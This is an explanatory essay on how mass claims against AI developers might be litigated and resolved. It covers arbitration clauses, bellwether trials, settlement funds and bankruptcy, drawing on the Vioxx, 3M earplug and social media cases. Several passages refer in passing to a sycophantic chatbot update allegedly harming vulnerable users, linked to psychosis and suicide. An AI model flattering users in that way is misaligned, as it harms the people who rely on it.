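Many consumers give up their right to join a class action before anything goes wrong. Online services often require users to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required arbitration, barred class actions, and gave new users 30 days to opt out.

The Supreme Court has enforced arbitration clauses that bar class actions, even when they leave people with no practical way to claim. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California law treated many bans on consumer class actions as unfair, but the Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode that law. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Court enforced the clause even though a merchant could recover at most $38,549 and the expert evidence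 might have cost over $1 million. For people who each lose a few hundred dollars to a faulty model, these clauses are the biggest obstacle, because they apply however similar the claims are.

People who suffer serious injuries have more ways around arbitration. In California, a wrongful death claim belongs to the family, so an arbitration clause the deceased accepted generally does not bind them. Minors can usually cancel their contracts. The Tumbler Ridge victims are not suing as users. Adult survivors such as Madden and Brooks are more exposed to arbitration, although a company that litigates for long enough can lose its right to arbitrate. A defendant that is not a party to the terms may also struggle to rely on them. Microsoft failed to compel arbitration of a proposed class suit over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft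 Gets Trimmed*.

For everyone else, plaintiffs' lawyers have developed mass arbitration. They recruit thousands of clients through advertising and file a separate arbitration demand for each. Consumer and employment arbitration rules generally make the company pay most of the fees, on the assumption that few people will file. When about 6,000 DoorDash couriers filed demands in 2019, the company faced nearly $12 million in fees before any hearing. It refused to pay, and in 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate more than 5,000 of the claims, as its contract required.

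Suppose 10,000 users each claim to have lost $300 because of a faulty model, and the developer must pay $1,900 in arbitration fees for each claim. The fees come to $19 million and the claimed losses to $3 million, so the developer would save money by paying everyone in full without checking whether the model caused their losses. This pressure helps claimants who have no proof as much as those with good cases. Arbitrators also decide mostly in private and don't set precedents, so later victims would learn little about the flaw.

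Companies have responded by rewriting their terms. Under OpenAI's 2024 version, if 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, an arbitrator hears them in batches of up to 50, with one set of fees per batch. The 10,000 users would form 200 batches, and at $1,900 per batch the fees would fall from $19 million to $380,000. Courts have also grown less willing to make companies pay in advance. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to order Samsung to pay about $4 million in fees for some 35,000 claimants, because they had not proved they had arbitration agreements with the company.

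Amazon instead dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after customers filed more than 75,000 arbitration demands over recordings made by its Alexa devices. Customers could then sue in court and bring class actions again.

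## Bellwether trials and what they reveal about the remaining claims

Coordination puts thousands of cases before one judge, but no judge can try them all. At one trial a week, the nearly 3,000 social media cases before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles would take almost 58 years. Judges therefore try a few cases first and leave the lawyers to settle the rest in light of the results. These first cases are called bellwether trials, after the belled sheep that leads a flock, but their results don't bind the other plaintiffs.

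### From fact sheet to verdict

Each plaintiff first completes a fact sheet, a questionnaire answered under oath. In a chatbot case, she would state which account she used and when, what illnesses she already had, and what injury she blames on the model. The judge or the lawyers use the fact sheets to choose a discovery pool, the group of cases in which both sides collect medical records and question the plaintiff, her family and her doctors. They then narrow this pool to the cases that will go to trial.

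Pretrial rulings on experts and on motions to end cases early take months. The Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 10 Pretrial Schedule and Bellwether Selection* called for the first briefs on these questions by 7 May 2025, hearings on the order of the trials in late June and on the motions in mid-July, and the final trial papers in September.

Some cases drop out before trial. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026), Kuhl set aside three cases in her newest pool because the lawyers could not reach their own clients, leaving eight. The plaintiffs wanted to narrow the pool further before paying for expert reports, but Kuhl sided with the companies and required the reports first.

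After a few verdicts, lawyers can start to price the other claims. If plaintiffs win 10 of 16 trials, and the average award when they win is $500,000, a typical claim is worth about $312,500 before costs. Verdicts can also change the number of claims. Carrie Karis, a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, told The Am Law Litigation Daily (2021) that plaintiffs' lawyers were watching each result as they decided which claims to pursue and whether to file more.

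Federal law provides only a weak basis for bellwether trials. In a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, Beisner, Miller and colleagues (2020), who work for a corporate defence firm, object that Congress created multidistrict litigation for pretrial work only. The Supreme Court held in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998) that the judge in charge cannot keep other districts' cases for trial, so federal bellwether trials often require the parties' consent. *Ten Principles* likewise says that the practice rests on the litigants' acquiescence and not on rules or legislation. Whitney's guide for federal judges, *Bellwether Trials in MDL Proceedings* (2019), advises that such trials don't suit every proceeding. The ChatGPT cases avoid the *Lexecon* limit because a California coordination judge can try cases as well as prepare them.

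### Who chooses the test cases

Drug & Device Law's *Building a Better Bellwether* (2021) lists three ways to select bellwether cases, following a classification by Judge Eldon Fallon, who presided over the federal Vioxx cases. The court can draw cases at random, the judge can choose them, or the parties can. Most orders combine these methods.

The choice of method can matter more than the verdicts. In two hypothetical groups of 1,000 claims each, strong claims win 80% of the time, middling ones 50% and weak ones 20%. Group A has 200 strong claims, 600 middling and 200 weak. Group B has 100 strong, 300 middling and 600 weak. If every claim went to trial, plaintiffs would win 50% of the time in group A and 35% in group B.

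| How the test cases are chosen | Expected win rate, group A | Expected win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 35% |
| Plaintiffs choose their strongest | 80% | 80% |
| The company chooses the weakest | 20% | 20% |
| Each side chooses half | 50% | 50% |
| The judge chooses middling cases | 50% | 50% |

Only random selection distinguishes the two groups. When each side chooses half the cases, the biases cancel out in group A only because it happens to have as many weak claims as strong ones. A federal appeals court addressed this problem in *In re Chevron* (1997). The trial judge had planned to try 30 of some 3,000 claims over oil waste beneath a Houston housing development, with each side picking 15. The appeals court ruled that he could not use the results to decide anything for the other plaintiffs, because the 15 best and 15 worst cases are not a representative sample.

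Law360's *Random Selection Is Best For MDL Bellwether Trials* notes that the federal judges' manual on complex litigation endorses random selection, yet many courts still let the parties choose. This is partly justified, because a random draw may produce a plaintiff who never used the product or has stopped answering her lawyer, and a small sample can easily miss a rare but serious injury. The parties' picks show roughly how much the best and worst claims are worth. To choose typical cases, a judge has to identify them from the fact sheets, before anyone has tested the evidence.

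Settlements distort the sample further. Suppose the plaintiffs pick five strong cases, the company picks five weak ones, and the company then settles four of the strong ones. That leaves one strong case and five weak ones for juries, so plaintiffs win 30% of the trials on average in either group.

The company may be willing to pay far more to settle a test case than the case itself is worth. If it faces 3,000 other claims, and a loss would raise the price of settling each of them by $10,000, the loss would cost it $30 million on top of the verdict. With an even chance of losing, avoiding the trial is worth an extra $15 million. The plaintiff usually has no stake in the other claims, and so has good reason to accept a generous offer. If the terms are confidential, the other plaintiffs don't learn the amount. Plaintiffs' lawyers who represent hundreds of clients want to keep settlements high,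 and can drop a weak case before a jury rejects it.

### The 3M earplug trials

The largest recent set of test trials concerned Combat Arms earplugs, which the US Army issued between 2003 and 2015. Veterans claimed that 3M and its subsidiary Aearo had concealed a design defect that damaged their hearing. By June 2021 the litigation included more than 230,000 claims, while the next largest MDL had just over 30,000. Judge Casey Rodgers, in Pensacola, Florida, held 16 trials in about 14 months.

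Lawsuit Information Center's *3M Earplugs Litigation News*, a law firm's page, explains that the two sides took turns picking cases and that Rodgers picked some herself. The first trial combined three plaintiffs, who won a total of $7.1 million. 3M won the second. Plaintiffs won the third and fourth, but 3M won the ninth and tenth, which left each side with five wins. Bloomberg Government's *3M to Appeal $110 Million Verdict in Latest Combat Earplug Trial* (2022) reports that a jury then awarded two veterans $15 million each in compensation and $40 million each in punitive damages. The sixteenth jury awarded James Beal $77.5 million in May 2022. By then 3M had lost ten of the trials, and the verdicts against it totalled more than $300 million, according to JURIST's *Federal jury orders 3M to pay $77.5M to veteran* (2022).

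Both sides found encouragement in the same results. After winning the ninth trial, 3M called the verdict further evidence that plaintiffs would face "significant challenges", while the veterans' lawyers pointed out that most juries so far had found the earplugs defective (Bloomberg Government's *3M Gets Verdict in Its Favor in Latest Combat Earplug Test Trial* (2021) quotes both). The results after ten trials would have suggested that the claims were even, but plaintiffs won five of the next six.

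The awards were even less predictable than the wins. Two of the 16 trials produced over 60% of the money. The verdicts averaged about $16 million for each of the 19 plaintiffs, including those who received nothing. Multiplying that average by 230,000 claims would give more than $3.6 trillion, and 3M settled for a tiny fraction of that. The average was a poor basis for valuing the remaining claims because juries had awarded punitive damages repeatedly for the same conduct and the plaintiffs were not a random sample.

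More surprisingly, juries disagreed about questions that didn't depend on the individual plaintiff. In April 2022 one jury found no design defect, as Law360's *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* records, although other juries had found the same earplug defective. The plaintiffs' states had different laws, which may explain part of the disagreement, but jurors can also weigh the same evidence differently. A single trial is therefore weak evidence of how other juries will answer even a shared question.

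### How much sixteen trials can prove

If the 16 trials had been a random sample, the usual formula would give a rough range for the plaintiffs' true win rate. The observed rate p is 10/16, or 62.5%, and the number of trials n is 16. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.625 × 0.375/16), or about 0.121. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

0.625 ± 1.96 × 0.121 = 0.39 to 0.86

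The true win rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%, or from 39% to 82% using a formula better suited to small samples. If a winning plaintiff receives $500,000 on average, 1,000 similar claims could be worth anywhere from $195 million to $430 million, and uncertainty about the size of the awards would widen that range. To reduce the margin of error in the win rate to five percentage points, the court would need about 360 trials, which would take more than 22 years at 16 trials a year.

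The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the parties chose the cases strategically, the estimate would be biased, and more trials would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

Claims over a chatbot would need separate estimates for different kinds of plaintiff, because one overall win rate is little use to a plaintiff who is unlike the others. Suppose that four traits matter: whether the user was a minor, was already ill, used the faulty version or an earlier one, and talked to the model for days or months. With two options for each trait, there are 16 kinds of plaintiff, so 16 trials would provide one of each. Splitting the trials by age alone leaves eight in each half, and five wins out of eight give an interval of 29% to 96% for the true win rate. With four trials in a subgroup, three wins are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 99%.

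Lawyers can do somewhat better by assuming that each trait has the same effect whatever the others are. They could then use all 16 trials to estimate the effect of prior illness. But prior illness may matter much more for someone who talks to the model every night for six months, so the assumption could easily be wrong for the most serious claims.

### The social media trials of 2026

The social media cases in Los Angeles are the closest precedent for the ChatGPT litigation. They also allege psychological injury from the design of a digital product, and California is coordinating them under the same procedure. Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026) reports that the court chose a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., and two other plaintiffs for the first test trials. K.G.M. had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled for undisclosed sums before her trial.

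At trial, Meta and YouTube blamed the plaintiff's troubled home life. In March 2026 the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Judge Kuhl denied the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

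No other plaintiff in the Los Angeles proceeding has reached a verdict. The next plaintiff, R.K.C., was due for trial in July, but settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap and then dropped his claims against Meta without payment. Kuhl then decided to try two teenagers' cases together in October. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that a lawyer for Meta had called them "fundamentally different cases". Kuhl thought them similar enough for one jury, and rejected the argument that differences in the plaintiffs' social media use, mental health and injuries would confuse jurors.

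The jury never had to resolve those differences. When jury selection began on 28 October, only Meta and Snap were still defendants. Meta said that one plaintiff had used TikTok far more than Meta's own apps, and that her personal circumstances were a substantial factor in her struggles (ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026)). Two days later, Meta settled. Snap settled with both plaintiffs the following Monday, which ended the trial before it had properly started (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

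Of the first four plaintiffs due for trial, one received a verdict, and it was against only two of the four companies she had sued. One win out of one is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 3% to 100% across the nearly 3,000 claims. The verdict showed that a jury would blame a platform's design for a young person's illness despite evidence of trouble at home, which nobody had known before. If the appeal court overturns the verdict on a legal ground, its ruling may weaken every other claim too.

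The day before K.G.M.'s verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading consumers and endangering children, according to California Insider's *After Landmark Verdict, Next Trial Over Social Media Harms*. That amount doesn't indicate what an injured person might recover, because it penalized Meta's conduct towards the public. Meta's settlement with the states in August left the individual cases in Los Angeles unresolved. Kuhl has scheduled three of them for 16 March 2027, and another trial for 6 August.

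### Why the other plaintiffs are not bound

A verdict binds only the parties to the case. If a jury had rejected K.G.M.'s claim, the other plaintiffs could still have presented the same arguments and documents to another jury. The Rhode Center's *Bellwether Trials*, part of a Stanford guide to multidistrict litigation, warns that even drawing inferences from test cases raises concerns about autonomy and due process, because the people affected have not had their own claims considered.

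Robert Parker, a judge in Texas, tried to go further in *Cimino v. Raymark*. In 1990 he had about 2,300 asbestos cases, which would have taken more than six years to try at 30 a month. He sorted the plaintiffs into five groups by disease and had juries decide 160 sample cases. The average awards ranged from about $540,000 for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, to $1.2 million for mesothelioma, a cancer. Parker planned to award each remaining plaintiff the average for their disease.

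In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected the plan. Texas law required proof of causation and damages for each person, and the Seventh Amendment entitled the defendant to have a jury decide both. No jury had considered whether the defendant's asbestos had injured any individual plaintiff among those remaining. The Supreme Court later raised a similar objection to "Trial by Formula" in *Wal-Mart*.

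Parker's sample was far better than most, because he had 160 verdicts instead of 16 and had held a hearing on whether they were representative. His method could also have come close to the right total, though, as with proportional liability, some people would have received too much and others too little. Individual trials are inaccurate too, because two juries can value the same injury very differently, and averaging reduces that variation. Another federal appeals court accepted the method in *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), in which a random sample of 137 claims was used to determine compensation for 9,541 victims of torture, killing and disappearance in the Philippines.

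California's courts are unlikely to use a sample of ChatGPT users' claims to decide the rest. In *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014), a trial judge used evidence about 21 of 260 loan officers to calculate unpaid overtime for all of them, with a margin of error of 43%. California's Supreme Court overturned the judgment, partly because the sample was too small and not properly random and partly because the bank had been unable to defend itself against individual claims. The court left some room for better statistical evidence, but suicides and psychoses would be much harder to sample than overtime.

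A company that loses a test case can be bound by the result more easily than plaintiffs who stayed out of it. Since *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), federal judges have been able to bar a defendant from contesting an issue it has already lost against someone else. After DuPont lost three trials over C8, a chemical that had contaminated drinking water in Ohio and West Virginia, a judge barred it from disputing duty, breach and foreseeability in later cases. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2022. Later plaintiffs still had to prove that the chemical had made them ill. Courts hesitate to apply the rule when earlier verdicts conflict, so 3M's six wins helped protect the company. The rule gives an AI developer another reason to settle, before trial, the cases it is most likely to lose.

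### One jury or several

Companies object even more strongly to a single trial that binds everyone. Judge Richard Posner explained why in *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995). Haemophiliacs had caught HIV from blood products, and the manufacturers faced about 300 negligence lawsuits. They had won 12 of the first 13 trials, but a trial judge certified a class so that one jury could decide whether they had been negligent, with individual questions left for separate cases afterward.

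Posner's court overturned the class certification. He estimated that if the 300 suits continued separately with similar results to those so far, the companies might lose about 25 and pay $5 million in each, for a total of $125 million. A class might have 5,000 members and expose them to $25 billion in liability. Posner wrote that one jury would "hold the fate of an industry in the palm of its hand", and that companies facing that risk would settle even if they were likely to win. He also objected that the jury would have to apply a blend of 50 states' negligence laws that no state had adopted, and that later juries might re-examine what the first had decided.

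The comparison exaggerates the effect of using a single jury, because most of the gap between $125 million and $25 billion comes from the number of people claiming. Holding that number fixed isolates the jury's effect. If all 5,000 people claim $5 million each and plaintiffs have a 1 in 13 chance of winning, the companies' expected payment is about $1.9 billion, however the court organises the trials. The standard deviation of the total payment is about $6.7 billion if one jury decides every claim, but about $94 million if 5,000 juries each decide one claim independently. Cases B and A differ in the same way, but here the trial procedure creates the correlation.

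Bellwether trials fall in between. If the parties settled all 5,000 claims at the average result of 16 independent trials, the standard deviation would be a quarter of the single-jury figure (√16 = 4), or about $1.7 billion. One unusual jury would still affect the settlement amount, but it could not by itself bankrupt a company. Holding several trials would also protect claimants, who could lose everything if a single unsympathetic jury decided all the claims.

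Results before one judge are not fully independent, however. In 2020 Rodgers ruled that 3M could not argue that it had merely followed the government's specifications. The ruling removed that defence from all 16 trials, so any error in it affected every one. A mistake about whether ChatGPT is a product would similarly affect all the coordinated cases. Using several juries reduces the risk of a freak verdict, but only an appeal can correct a judge's legal error.

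### What a chatbot trial could settle

Judge Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date in the ChatGPT cases as of early December 2026. The group has grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

A first trial would reveal the most about OpenAI's own conduct. Jurors would hear what tests the company ran before it released GPT-4o, what it knew about the model's effect on vulnerable users, and whether a less agreeable design was practical. Later plaintiffs could reuse the documents, expert analysis and, in many cases, recorded testimony. Even if the first plaintiff lost, lawyers would know which witnesses jurors believed and which arguments failed.

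The trial would be much less useful for assessing causation in the other claims, because users' conversations, medical histories and losses differ. Even the answers to shared questions depend on the model version and the date. OpenAI knew more about sycophancy in May 2025 than in March, and a finding that it tested the April update carelessly would not help someone who had used only an earlier version.

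Schulman could make a verdict more useful by asking the jury separately whether OpenAI was careful and whether ChatGPT caused the injury. A simple verdict for OpenAI would not show which question decided the case. A finding that the company was careful would worry every other plaintiff, while doubt about causation might reflect one person's medical history. He could also draw cases at random within groups, such as minors and adults with an earlier diagnosis, and keep replacements ready from the same group in case a plaintiff settles. With 33 lawsuits, each group would have only a few cases, but a larger failure could produce enough claims for the method to work.

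## Settlement funds and bankruptcy

Test trials give both sides a rough idea of what the claims are worth. A company that wants to end the litigation can then offer a global settlement, a single agreement meant to resolve all or nearly all the claims. The company pays into a settlement fund, and an administrator divides the money among claimants by fixed rules.

A fund can pay people who would lose in court. In the earlier example of 6,000 psychosis admissions, each patient had only a 17% chance of being a victim of the faulty update, so none of them could prove causation. A fund could pay each of them a sixth of a full award. The two sides can agree to this kind of proportional liability even though most judges won't impose it.

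### The Vioxx settlement

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because of its cardiovascular risks. Three years later it faced about 26,000 lawsuits on behalf of some 47,000 claimants. After 18 trials, Merck signed an agreement with the leading plaintiffs' lawyers that offered $4.85 billion for heart attacks, sudden cardiac deaths and ischaemic strokes (Merck, 2007). The deal cost the company about nine months' profit. Analysts had expected it to pay as much as $25 billion, according to California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*.

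Each claimant had to pass three tests, which the agreement called gates. She needed medical records of the injury, proof that she had received at least 30 Vioxx pills within 60 days, and proof that she had the drug shortly before the injury (within 14 days, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Litigation strategy leads Merck to $4.85 billion Vioxx settlement*). The Vioxx Claims Administrator (2009) told claimants in a letter that the medical records had to date from the time of the injury, so a doctor's affidavit written years later did not count. Claimants did not have to prove that Vioxx had caused their heart attacks.

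Claimants who passed received points based on the severity of their injury, how long they had taken the drug, their age and their other cardiovascular risks, and the minimum payment was $5,000, the Sun Journal reported at the time. A smoker would expect fewer points than a non-smoker with the same injury, because the smoker's heart attack was more likely to have another cause.

Merck's settlement divided fixed funds among the accepted points. If a fund holds $100 million and the accepted claims total 1 million points, each point is worth $100. If late paperwork adds another 250,000 points, the value falls to $80. Merck therefore knew its maximum bill from the start, while the claimants bore the risk that more people would qualify than expected. The agreement put $4 billion into a fund for heart attacks and $850 million into a separate fund for strokes, so that extra claims for one injury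 would not reduce payments for the other.

The administrator's staff reviewed each claim at least twice. If they rejected it, a committee of lawyers from both sides could still admit it, and by October 2009 the committee had admitted more than 8,100 claims, or about 16% of everyone who enrolled. Rigid rules about documents would have excluded all of those people. Merck could also admit a limited number of claims that the committee had refused. Because the fund was fixed, admitting one more person cost Merck nothing and gained it a signed promise not to sue, but it reduced the other claimants' payments by lowering the value of each point.

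A rejected claimant could appeal to a special master, a court-appointed lawyer whose decision was final. She could instead go back to court, but she could use only evidence she had already shown the administrator. In the federal cases, she then had 30 days to produce an expert report.

Any plaintiff in multidistrict litigation can refuse a settlement, so a company wants assurance that paying for one will end the litigation. If the plaintiffs with the strongest claims refuse, the company pays for the weak claims and still faces the trials it most fears. AP's *Vioxx settlement costs Merck $4.85-billion* (2007) reports that the deal would bind Merck only if 85% of plaintiffs joined. The agreement also put pressure on plaintiffs' lawyers by requiring any lawyer who enrolled one client to recommend the deal to every eligible client and, as far as ethics rules allowed, stop representing those who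 refused.

More than 99.5% of eligible claimants joined the settlement, 51,036 in all. Those who refused would lose their lawyers. The law professors Howard Erichson and Benjamin Zipursky objected that clients can't freely consent on such terms, and they have a point. The high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that the settlement was fair.

Claimants kept only part of their awards. Their lawyers had expected fees of 33–40%, or about $1.6 billion to $2 billion in total, but Judge Eldon Fallon capped them at 32%. From that share he awarded about $315 million to the lawyers who had done the work common to all the cases. Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers may also hold liens, which entitle them to recover the cost of treating the injury from the award. Someone with a $100,000 award and a $15,000 lien would have kept $53,000 after a 32% fee, before paying her lawyer's expenses.

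By mid-2010 the administrator had paid about 33,000 people a total of about $4.35 billion, an average of $132,000 each. This was less than six years after the drug's withdrawal and less than three years after the agreement, which is fast for a mass tort. But roughly a third of those who enrolled received nothing from the fund.

The agreement also excluded anyone who had not already sued or registered a claim with Merck. That was tolerable because Merck had stopped selling Vioxx three years earlier, and the proximity gate was based on the assumption that the drug did its harm soon after people took it. Asbestos can cause cancer 40 years after exposure, so a similar cut-off would exclude many of its victims.

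The 3M earplug settlement of August 2023 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion by 2029 if 98% of claimants joined, and more than 99% did. The average for the some 250,000 claimants is only about $24,000, partly because hearing loss is less serious than a fatal heart attack. Claimants could take a fixed sum quickly or wait for an individual assessment, which might get them more.

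### What AI companies have paid

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over pirated books, produced the largest known settlement with an AI developer. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or about $3,100 per book before fees and costs. Judge William Alsup at first withheld preliminary approval because he wanted a final list of the books and a clearer claims process. He granted approval later in September.

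Copyright law makes this kind of settlement easy to price because a court may award between $750 and $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, without proof of the author's losses. For 482,000 books, the range is about $360 million to $72 billion. The administrator only needs to know whether a book is on the list and who owns the rights. There is no such list for users with psychosis, and no statute sets damages for their illness.

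*Garcia* is closer to an alignment failure. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas for undisclosed amounts. The companies may well have paid the families more, or sooner, because they could keep the terms secret. But the next family has no known amount to compare its own offer with, and outsiders cannot tell whether the settlements were large enough to make such harm expensive for the companies.

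### What each figure for Meta covers

Reports of what Meta must pay over harm to young people range from $942 million to $18 billion because they describe different cases and count different payments.

The $942 million is a court judgment, not a settlement. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta on 6 August to pay $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, including $420 million for treatment. The other $375 million is in penalties that followed from the March verdict, at $5,000 for each of the 75,000 violations the jury found. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but Judge Bryan Biedscheid allowed five years of spending and reduced the total again because other platforms share responsibility. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child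 safeguards for Meta*.

The larger figures come from a settlement with most of the other states on 26 August, eight days after a federal trial began. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the agreement's payment schedules.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $942 million | New Mexico's judgment: penalties and a fund to reduce the harm |
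| $12.2 billion | The part of the multistate settlement that Meta must pay whatever happens |
| $16.7 billion | Ten instalments to the states, including those that depend on Meta's rivals |
| $17.2 billion | The same, plus $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million for older complaints about Facebook users' data |
| About $18 billion | The same, plus a separate settlement with Texas |

The Texas settlement accounts for the difference between Meta's total of about $18 billion and the states' total of $17 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the Texas settlement at more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) counted 52 attorneys general, including Texas's, while the California Attorney General's office counted 51, without Texas's, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). New Mexico is on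 neither list, so its $942 million would be additional if it survives the appeal.

Even the $12.2 billion overstates the cost to Meta, since most of it is spread over almost a decade. The ten guaranteed instalments total $11.7 billion, but at an interest rate of 5% they are worth about $9.7 billion today.

The states receive this money and can spend it on programmes such as crisis lines, youth programmes and phone-free schools. The agreement does not create a claims process for teenagers who became ill, and it does not resolve their own lawsuits. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. Meta has agreed to pay far more than Merck did in the Vioxx settlement, but its agreement ends much less of the litigation against it.

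### Settlements that change the product

Merck and 3M had both stopped selling the products at issue before they settled, so there was nothing left to redesign. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated copies of the books but did not have to retrain or withdraw any model. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, but it announced that change before settling the pending lawsuits.

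The multistate agreement with Meta goes much further. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and the apps will block them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction. Meta must also hide the number of likes, let teenagers choose a feed without personalised recommendations, and accept an independent auditor.

Biedscheid had refused to order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms. He thought the First Amendment and Section 230 might forbid such an order, and that restricting one company would drive its users to competitors. In the multistate settlement, Meta agreed to let teenagers turn autoplay off. A company can therefore agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose, which is a strong argument for settling cases about design.

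New Mexico's order is stricter in other ways. Its cap of 90 hours a month on teenagers' use is looser than two hours a day, but it applies regardless of parents' wishes. The order also requires Meta to prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots. Meta expressed surprise that people misused the chatbots, but Biedscheid found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general thinks the other states settled for less protection than his state had won.

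The multistate settlement is also meant to change the products of Meta's rivals. Meta owes the last $5 billion only if its main rivals accept similar time limits and the most profitable of them make comparable payments. A similar term could suit AI, because sycophancy is common to several developers' models. A settlement with one developer might require it to test every update for sycophancy before release, and to pay more once its competitors do the same. But the rivals haven't signed anything, and each may prefer to keep the users who leave the company that settled.

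### A fund created by statute

Legislatures can create a fund without waiting for a lawsuit. Congress created the taxpayer-funded September 11th Victim Compensation Fund 11 days after the 2001 attacks, as part of a rescue package for the airlines. A family that accepted an award gave up the right to sue the airlines or almost anyone else, except the terrorists and their accomplices. Congress also limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage, so those who sued had to compete for a limited amount of money.

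The special master, Kenneth Feinberg, estimated what each person who died would have earned. He added $250,000 for that person's suffering and $100,000 each for a spouse and any dependents, then subtracted life insurance and similar payments. By the time the fund finished in June 2004, it had paid more than $7 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. The families of about 97% of the dead took part, and the average award for a death was about $2 million. One of the families that sued did not settle until 2011.

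The fund was quick because it avoided most of what makes mass tort cases slow. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone had been careless, and the cause of death was rarely in doubt. The fund had no fixed budget, so a generous award to one family did not reduce another's. Feinberg had 120 days to decide each claim, and nobody could appeal to a court.

However, the fund did not cover rescue workers who fell ill years later from the dust, because it required treatment soon after the attacks. Congress reopened it for them in 2011 with a limited budget. By 2019 the money was running short, and the administrator announced cuts to payments of up to 70%. Congress then removed the budget limit.

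A chatbot's victims would be much harder to identify than people in a collapsed building. A statute could still pay victims fixed amounts without requiring them to prove carelessness. But a taxpayer-financed fund costs the developer nothing, and if victims must also give up their lawsuits, the developer may end up better off than if Congress had done nothing.

### When claims exceed what the company owns

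A company that cannot pay can file for bankruptcy, usually under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which allows it to keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors. Filing triggers an automatic stay that halts lawsuits and collection efforts against the company. Without the stay, the plaintiffs whose trials came first could take everything. States can generally continue suits to enforce their consumer laws, but they have to collect any money through the bankruptcy. If the company is liquidated, penalties rank behind compensation for victims.

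Victims rank behind lenders who hold security. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and owes $30 billion to lenders who can seize its chips and data centres, $80 billion to injured users, and $20 billion to suppliers and other creditors without security. The secured lenders take their $30 billion first. The remaining $20 billion covers 20% of the $100 billion owed to everyone else, so a user with a $100,000 claim receives $20,000.

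Someone has to value the users' claims before doing this arithmetic. A bankruptcy judge can estimate claims that would take too long to try, though for personal injuries she estimates only the total, not what each victim gets. Estimates can differ widely. After the maker of the Dalkon Shield went bankrupt, the two sides' estimates ran from about $1 billion to $7 billion, and in 1987 a judge settled on $2.475 billion. In 2014 another judge put the asbestos liability of Garlock, a gasket maker, at $125 million, when the claimants had asked for at least $1 billion. He distrusted Garlock's past settlements as a guide because some plaintiffs' lawyers had concealed evidence that other companies' products were to blame.

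The company can then put money or shares into a trust, which takes over the claims and pays them under a grid. The asbestos company Johns-Manville, which filed for bankruptcy in 1982, set the pattern. Its trust began paying victims in full in 1988 but ran out of cash within about two years. Since being reorganised, it has paid between 5% and 10% of each claim's value.

A trust should account for later victims when it sets the percentage of each claim it will pay. If it has $2 billion and expects $4 billion of present claims and $6 billion of future ones, it can pay everyone 20%. If it pays present claimants 50%, nothing is left for future claimants. In 1994 Congress created a special procedure for asbestos companies that lets a court send all present and future claims to a trust if a lawyer represents the future claimants and at least 75% of voting claimants approve.

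That procedure does not cover AI. A developer would have to rely on the general rules, which may leave some later victims outside the bankruptcy. In *Piper Aircraft* (1995), a federal appeals court held that people who might be hurt in future crashes had no claim in the manufacturer's bankruptcy if they had no previous connection with the company or its aircraft. By the same reasoning, a user who talked to a faulty model before the bankruptcy and fell ill afterwards probably has a claim, but someone who first downloads the weights two years later may not. She may have nobody to sue if the developer no longer exists by then.

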